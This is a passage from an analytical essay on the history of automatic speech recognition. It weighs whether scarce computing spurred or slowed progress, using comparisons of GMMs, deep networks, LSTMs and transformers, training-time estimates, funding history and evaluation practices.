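The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more training text. An influential 2020 rule put too much weight on network size, and a 2022 study found that network size and the amount of text should grow together. Ellis and Morgan sought the same kind of balance in 1999 and recommended about 25 frames of speech per parameter.

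The paper extrapolates these results to a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for 2023 based on the trend among notable models.

| Source of gain | Saving in training compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Fixed improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

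The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, that gain might have been only 20-fold. A laboratory with little computing would therefore have seen much slower algorithmic progress than one with a lot, even if both had read the same papers.

The exact totals are much less reliable than the general pattern. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the totals are extrapolated far beyond that size. Changing the difference between the two designs' exponents by 25% can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might reduce the gap.

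The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no improvement over time when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its design is always about twice as efficient.

### Whether deep networks were scale-dependent in speech

If deep networks for speech depended on scale in the same way, their lead over GMMs should have grown with the amount of training speech. The table compares the two methods on small and large datasets.

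| Test | Training speech | GMM | Deep network | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (phone errors) | about 3 hours | 21.7% | 20.7% | 5% |
| Voice search (sentence errors) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Hub5'00 | 309 hours | 23.6% | 15.8% | 33% |
| Hub5'00 | 2,000 hours | 21.7% | 14.4% | 34% |
| 2003 telephone test | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.9% | 31% |
| 2003 telephone test | 2,000 hours | 23.0% | 15.6% | 32% |

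The network's lead over the GMM seems to grow quickly up to 309 hours of speech and then stop growing, but the early growth comes from comparing different tasks and different measures of error. Yu and colleagues note that the networks also differed, with 761 output states for voice search and 9,304 for their Switchboard network. Other tasks do not fit the pattern. The lead was 7% on broadcast news with 50 hours of speech and 9% on YouTube with 1,400 hours, both measured against a GMM that adapted to each speaker.

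Only the comparisons between 309 and 2,000 hours of training data keep the task fixed. The network's lead grew by about one percentage point on each test, too little to show clearly that it depends on scale. Against the larger GMM with fMPE, the network's lead on Hub5'00 was 27%, smaller than its lead over the plain GMM with 309 hours. So the advantage of deep networks was roughly constant over this range.

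Deep networks' lead over GMMs grew with computing. On the same 309 hours of speech, it rose from 28% to 33% as training time increased from 5.4 to 19.8 days. Part of the increase came from updating the frame labels, which is a change of method, but the step from 9,304 to 32,000 output states mainly made the network larger. The GMM performed best with 9,304 states, so it could not use extra computing in this way. Deep networks were therefore scale-dependent, in that more computing could still improve their accuracy when it no longer helped GMMs.

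Droppo and Elibol provide the clearest measurement for later designs. Their exponents, 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, imply that every tenfold increase in a transformer's computing multiplies its efficiency advantage over an LSTM by 10^(0.197/0.167 − 1), or about 1.5. The same formula gives about 2.4 for the language model experiments. At the rate for speech, a million-fold increase in computing would make the transformer's advantage about 12 times as large. Droppo and Elibol left open whether a lower prediction loss would reduce WER similarly.

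## Explanations for the slow gains under scarcity

The deep network that overtook ordinary Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) in 2011 learned from telephone calls that laboratories had been using since the 1990s, so a lack of transcribed speech did not cause the long delay. Slow computers contributed more, because large networks took too long to train and researchers could test few ways of training them. Funding, evaluations and the needs of commercial products also shaped the field, but they explain less of the slow progress in accuracy.

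This history supports only a narrow version of the scarcity claim. Scarce computing led researchers to faster methods, but there is little sign that it led them to more accurate ones.

### Methods that needed scale

If good ideas existed but needed more computing than anyone had, they should have lost or tied in small experiments and won in large ones. Several did. Berkeley's networks lost to GMM systems in 1998, and the LSTM, invented in 1997, first led on TIMIT in 2013. Communications of the ACM similarly reports that neither unsupervised learning nor learning with many layers was new in Geoffrey Hinton's work after about 2005, but that better algorithms, more data and faster computers made both work much better than before.

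Weakly supervised training is an even clearer case. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), Baker, Deng and colleagues recommended the internet as a source of everyday speech and pointed out that some recordings had "weak" transcripts, such as closed captions. They also mentioned a project called the Million Hour Speech Corpus. Thirteen years later, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of such recordings. On the graphics processor that the Toronto group used in 2009, training Whisper Large V2 would have taken about 600 years.

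The explanation works less well if "scale" means hours of speech. Deep networks' lead over GMMs hardly changed between 309 and 2,000 hours of telephone calls. In another experiment, reported by Hinton and colleagues, IBM used a network to produce the features for a GMM that transcribed broadcast news. With 50 hours of training speech, the new features cut WER by 7%, from 18.8% to 17.5%. With 430 hours, they cut it by only 3%, from 16.0% to 15.5%. IBM had tripled the number of bell curves in the GMM for the larger training set, but the network seems to have stayed the same size. Before 2009, networks mainly lacked the computing to make them larger.

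### The number of experiments

Slow machines also limited how much researchers could learn by trial and error. TIMIT was small enough for the Toronto group to try many designs, but Hinton and colleagues say it was impossible to train all 192 combinations of eight depths, four layer widths and six input lengths. Accuracy on TIMIT did not depend much on the exact design, so the group could use the best networks as a starting point for larger tasks, on which they could try far fewer designs.

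One training run on Switchboard took 5.4 days on a graphics processor, so training 192 networks would have taken 2.8 years. An ordinary processor was 10 to 100 times slower, so the same training would have taken 28 to 280 years.

The laboratories did not publish counts of their experiments, but published training times give a rough limit on how many full-size networks a laboratory could train on one machine.

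| Network | Time for one run | Most runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's largest, 1998 | 21 days | 17 |
| Microsoft, 9,304 output states | 5.4 days | 67 |
| Microsoft, 32,000 output states and new labels | 19.8 days | 18 |
| Microsoft, 157 million parameters | 59 days | 6 |
| Deep Speech 2, 2015, on 16 graphics processors | 3 to 5 days | 73 to 121 |

Researchers also used faster machines to train larger networks, so they could not always run more full-size experiments. But a group with fast machines could run many more small trials and could train networks large enough for depth to help.

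A shortage of experiments can explain why neural networks developed slowly, but not why GMMs stopped improving, because GMM experiments were much easier to run. Baker, Deng and colleagues credit faster computers with allowing "meaningful experiments that can be done in less than a day". At that rate, a group could test hundreds of changes to a GMM system in a year, yet accuracy on telephone speech improved little between 2004 and 2011.

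### The supply of transcribed speech

Baker, Deng and colleagues say the simplest and best way to improve a recogniser is to train it on more speech from the task at hand. Reddy and colleagues similarly say that companies got their competitive edge mostly from the massive amounts of data they could collect. If a shortage of transcribed speech was the main limit on progress, adding more should have cut errors sharply without any new method.

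By the 2000s, more training data improved GMMs only modestly. Going from 309 to 2,000 hours of telephone speech cut their errors by 8 to 16%, much less than switching to a deep network did.

Cambridge's 2000 system already used 248 hours of Switchboard speech, about 80% of the 309 hours used to train the 2011 network. Training that network took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken SPERT-II, Berkeley's specialised machine, about two years. Laboratories therefore had most of the necessary speech about a decade before they had enough computing power to train on it easily.

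The supply of transcribed speech became a tighter limit once networks could use much more of it. Deep Speech 2 kept improving with up to 12,000 hours of transcribed speech, an amount few laboratories could obtain. Most of the world's languages had a severe shortage throughout. wav2vec 2.0 later reduced the need for transcripts, but only by using far more computing.

### Pierce's letter and the funding gap

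Research also depends on funding. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui (古井, 2015) summarises its argument in a Japanese article named after the letter.

Pierce thought that general speech recognition was a long way off and that special-purpose recognisers could do very little. He argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. A general recogniser would therefore need about as much intelligence and knowledge of the language as a native speaker.

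He also accused the field of deception and of wasting money. He said that researchers' so-called experiments were merely experiences, and that they had spent a great deal of time and funding without establishing any basic, clear and certain knowledge.

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. The work resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher sent there by the Japanese telephone company NTT. DARPA also left the field for a time after its project ended in 1976. DARPA's *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a March 1987 workshop in San Diego, is evidence that the agency was funding such research again by then, so the gap lasted at most about 11 years.

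If a lack of money was the main cause of slow progress, accuracy should have stalled during the funding gap. Nobody can check this properly, because DARPA's first common test, Resource Management, dates from 1988. But hidden Markov models, the most important method of the next two decades, advanced during those years. IBM paid for its own work on them and had Tangora running by 1984. The gap probably reduced the number of groups and the variety of their ideas, but it did not stop the statistical approach.

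Pierce attributed the slow gains to recognisers' lack of knowledge of language. He was right that guessing from context is important, as better language models brought a larger improvement than any other change in IBM's 2015 system. He also thought recognisers needed a native speaker's intelligence, but dictation software became useful with models that only counted short word sequences.

### Evaluations that rewarded small steps

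After DARPA returned, its evaluations ranked laboratories by word error rate. In a talk titled *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) argued that this seemingly sensible practice often suppressed innovation. Researchers had tuned the leading approach for years, so almost any sufficiently new method would make more errors at first. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal paper under the same title, and Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996) commented on it in the same issue.

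Suppose an established recogniser has a WER of 20% after ten years of tuning. A new design starts at 25% but would reach 15% with the same work. A laboratory that enters the new design in this year's evaluation will score worse than its rivals, and may lose its funding before the design overtakes theirs. Bourlard called the established system's position a local minimum, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though a much better system exists. He described one successful line of work in which the error rate first rose to 130%.

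Some later events fit this argument closely, because judging the method by its first results would have been a mistake. Microsoft's first deep network for voice search made slightly more errors than the company's GMM system until the researchers changed the network's targets. Kingsbury's improved hybrid of 2009 still performed worse than a GMM and attracted little notice.

But the evaluations did not exclude unusual methods. Morgan's group entered the 1998 broadcast news test with networks that made about 50% more errors than Cambridge's GMM system. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues then described the approach in the DARPA workshop's own proceedings, in a paper that took its title, *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, from the earlier criticism. In 2002 DARPA began funding a "Novel Approaches" project within its programme on telephone speech and broadcast news. Researchers with new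 ideas therefore had a public test and some money, though few laboratories adopted their methods.

There is also a strong case for common evaluations. Baker, Deng and colleagues describe shared recordings and rigorous benchmarks as critical to developing better recognisers, and call DARPA's support essential. Nelson Morgan, one of those colleagues, had co-written the criticism 13 years earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a test can be necessary for comparing methods and still discourage work on methods that are not ready to be compared.

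Common tests also addressed part of Pierce's complaint. A laboratory could no longer claim success on recordings it had chosen itself, and others could check whether a change helped. Some evaluations included paired conditions, such as recognition with and without adaptation to the speaker, which made the effect of a single technique easier to see.

Deep networks benefited from this system, because the public result on Switchboard was harder to dismiss than the earlier one on Microsoft's private recordings. The evaluations probably slowed the early development of networks and then sped up their adoption. They were probably not the main obstacle, since IBM, Microsoft and Google could pay for their own research but did not move to deep networks until around 2010 to 2012.

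### Products that had to run in real time

Companies had a different reason to avoid methods that needed a lot of computing. Reddy and his co-authors, who included James Baker, say that Dragon's algorithms were simpler than those of other groups and offered a better balance of cost and performance, but did not stand out for low error rates.

Some researchers thought that commercial work had come too early. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique from the early 1990s, argued that machines were much further behind people than other researchers believed, who put the gap at about ten times as many errors and expected small improvements to close it. It argued that closing the gap required a revolution in thinking, with more basic research and less effort to sell a deficient technology. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared machines with people on six collections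 of speech. Machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

Companies valued faster decoding because their products had to work in real time, but this does not explain slow progress in research laboratories, which could ignore that requirement. One of Cambridge's full systems took 190 hours to transcribe an hour of speech and still made many errors.

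The need for fast decoding also does not explain why companies neglected neural networks. Robinson's small recurrent networks needed about 1/150 of the operations that a large GMM system needed to score every state, so they should have been attractive if decoding speed had been the main concern. The heavy computation was in training, which a company does on its own machines before it sells anything.

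### Missing ideas

Hinton and colleagues wrote that in the early 1990s "neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were adequate" for training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Several of them had helped invent the newer training methods, so they had some reason to emphasise algorithms. But their own results suggest the most novel of those methods mattered less than they first thought.

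A network with only two hidden layers and no pretraining beat one of the best discriminatively trained GMM systems when it had an output for each of thousands of context-dependent states. Larger networks could also be trained without pretraining, given carefully chosen initial weights, plenty of transcripts and a suitable number of examples between updates. These methods are simple and would not have been hard to understand in 1995.

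However, they would have been hard to discover. The two-layer network in Seide's depth experiments had about 24 million parameters. Training it with seven passes through 309 hours of speech would have taken SPERT-II about a year. A laboratory would have had to commit its best machine to one run without knowing which settings would work.

Four-fifths of those parameters connected the last hidden layer to the 9,304 output states. Using so many output states was one of the most valuable changes to the old hybrids, but it was also the reason the network needed so much computing, and few laboratories had enough to test whether the change worked.

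Hinton and colleagues add that slow training was one of the main obstacles to neural networks in the 1990s, and that pretraining helped partly by shortening it. It is therefore difficult to separate the effects of missing ideas from those of scarce computing, because better initial weights would have shortened each experiment, but finding them took many experiments.

Researchers' expectations also contributed to the slow gains. In 2009, Baker, Deng, Morgan and colleagues proposed six large research programmes, including speech in everyday noise, new languages and systems inspired by the brain. None was on larger neural networks, although Morgan had trained the largest networks of the 1990s and Deng soon helped to develop deep networks. In practice, networks were then used mainly to supply extra features to GMM systems, and even specialists did not expect them to replace the GMM within a few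 years.

### Scarcity as a cause of invention

The theory of induced innovation predicts that researchers who are short of computing will invent ways to use less of it. The gains in speed fit this prediction, since new search methods in the early 1990s cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred.

But speed also improved when computing was more plentiful. Within months of the Switchboard result, Google made its deep network decode about 18 times faster. Nvidia, which has as much access to graphics processors as anyone, built Parakeet to be smaller and faster than Whisper. A defender could reasonably reply that computing is always scarce for a service with millions of users, but then every developer would count as short of computing, and the claim would be nearly impossible to disprove.

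The evidence mostly suggests that scarce computing slowed gains in accuracy. Many of the methods that reduced errors, such as discriminative training and combining several recognisers, needed more computing. On Hub5'00, errors fell by just under 6% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by at least 8% a year from 2015 to 2022, when networks and training sets were far larger. The Toronto group developed its deep networks after graphics processors had given it about 80 times the speed of Berkeley's best machine.

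These comparisons are not controlled. The field also gained money, staff and data over the same years, so computing alone may not explain the faster progress. But the causal reading predicts that accuracy should improve more when computing is scarcer, and the comparisons show the opposite.

The evidence for the causal reading is therefore strong for the direction of research but weak for its total output. Scarcity may even have directed researchers towards less useful work. Sutton's complaint about ingenious methods with little lasting value applies to parts of the GMM era, when researchers developed several feature transformations that deep networks later made much less useful.

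### Scarcity as arithmetic

The arithmetic reading depends on slow growth in computing. In speech recognition, computing was scarce but grew quickly.

Reddy and his co-authors cite Moore's law, by which the computing available at a given cost doubles every 12 to 18 months. Doubling every 18 months gives roughly a 100-fold increase in a decade, which agrees with the growth in workstation speed up to about 1993. Algorithms would also have to improve 100-fold in a decade to account for half of the progress, and 100 million-fold (100⁴) to account for 80%.

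The search methods of the early 1990s came close to the first figure, but only for decoding speed, and nothing in the record comes close to the second.

The computing that researchers used did not always grow as fast as the computing they could buy. Training a large GMM system took about 67 times as many operations in 2012 as in 1998, by the rough estimates given earlier. Doubling every 18 months would have given a 650-fold increase. The estimates leave out discriminative training, which became more common, but they suggest that GMMs could not make full use of faster machines.

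When a model stops benefiting from scale, the calculated algorithmic share can be high even if few people invent anything important. The formula would then assign the largest share to algorithms in the years when telephone recognition improved least. A high share in those years would show that the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) had stopped benefiting from scale, but it would not show whether scarcity was valuable.

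### The choice of fields

The wider belief that algorithms account for most progress in fields short of computing may partly result from which fields people study. Grace warns that the best-known algorithmic problems may be those in which progress has been unusually fast or slow. Authors may also have a motive to choose impressive examples. Those writing a report to argue for more spending on scientific simulation, for instance, have reason to feature algorithms that improved quickly.

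Her survey contains some direct evidence of this bias. In recent competitions for Boolean satisfiability programs, performance improved by 5 to 15% a year. Researchers who chose the problems afterwards found much faster progress. Some of her most favourable evidence, on physics simulations and integer optimisation, also came from cases chosen after the improvement.

Studying only fields with fast algorithmic progress can inflate the average share of progress credited to algorithms. Suppose computing grows 100-fold in each of 100 fields, while algorithmic gains range evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from none to 100-fold. The average algorithmic share is then 31%. A study of only the ten fields with the fastest algorithmic progress would report an average of 49%, even though computing grew equally in all 100.

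Scarcity could make this bias worse, because historians are more likely to write about a field that developed excellent algorithms with little computing than about one that had little computing and made no progress. Grace recommends relying on competitions and on measurements planned in advance. Speech recognition does well by that standard, because NIST fixed its tests before anyone knew the results. But researchers seldom recorded how much computing they used, so estimates of the share of progress due to algorithms are less reliable than the error rates.

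### Old ideas and later credit

Defenders of the scarcity claim can argue that scarcity gave researchers time to find good ideas whose value appeared only when machines became faster. In their view, analysts then credited the gains to computing, though computing would have achieved little without the ideas. This is a better argument than any based on the share of progress due to algorithms.

The dates support part of this. Backpropagation for multilayer networks, time-delay networks, hybrids, recurrent recognisers, the LSTM and CTC all appeared between 1986 and 2006, before speech researchers used graphics processors widely. Hinton and colleagues call the introduction of a practical training method for hidden Markov models the field's biggest single advance, and that happened in the 1970s, when computing was scarcer than at any later time.

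The argument about credit is also sound. When a gain requires both a new idea and extra computing, the Shapley calculation gives each half the credit. But someone who asks what would have happened without either one of them could credit that one with the whole gain.

The dates do not show that scarcity produced the ideas. Computing was scarce for almost all of speech recognition's history before 2009, so ideas from that period would date from times of scarcity whether or not scarcity helped produce them. Useful ideas also kept appearing afterwards, including wav2vec 2.0's training task and Google's random codes. A fair test would compare groups with more and less computing in the same years. The few cases on record do not suggest that groups with less computing did better, since IBM, Carnegie Mellon, ATR and Berkeley all had better machines than most of their contemporaries.

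The content of the ideas is more informative than their dates. A researcher responding to a shortage of computing would presumably look for methods that use less of it. But Waibel's time-delay network took a few hundred times as much computing to train as the hidden Markov model it beat, and Baker's Dragon took several times as much to run as Hearsay-I. Their inventors were trying to model speech better and accepted the extra computing. The training method for hidden Markov models came from statisticians outside the field.

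Scarcity also had a drawback that this defence does not account for. The LSTM took sixteen years to achieve the best result on a major speech test, and CTC took eight. During those years, few researchers could learn what was wrong with the early versions or how to improve them.
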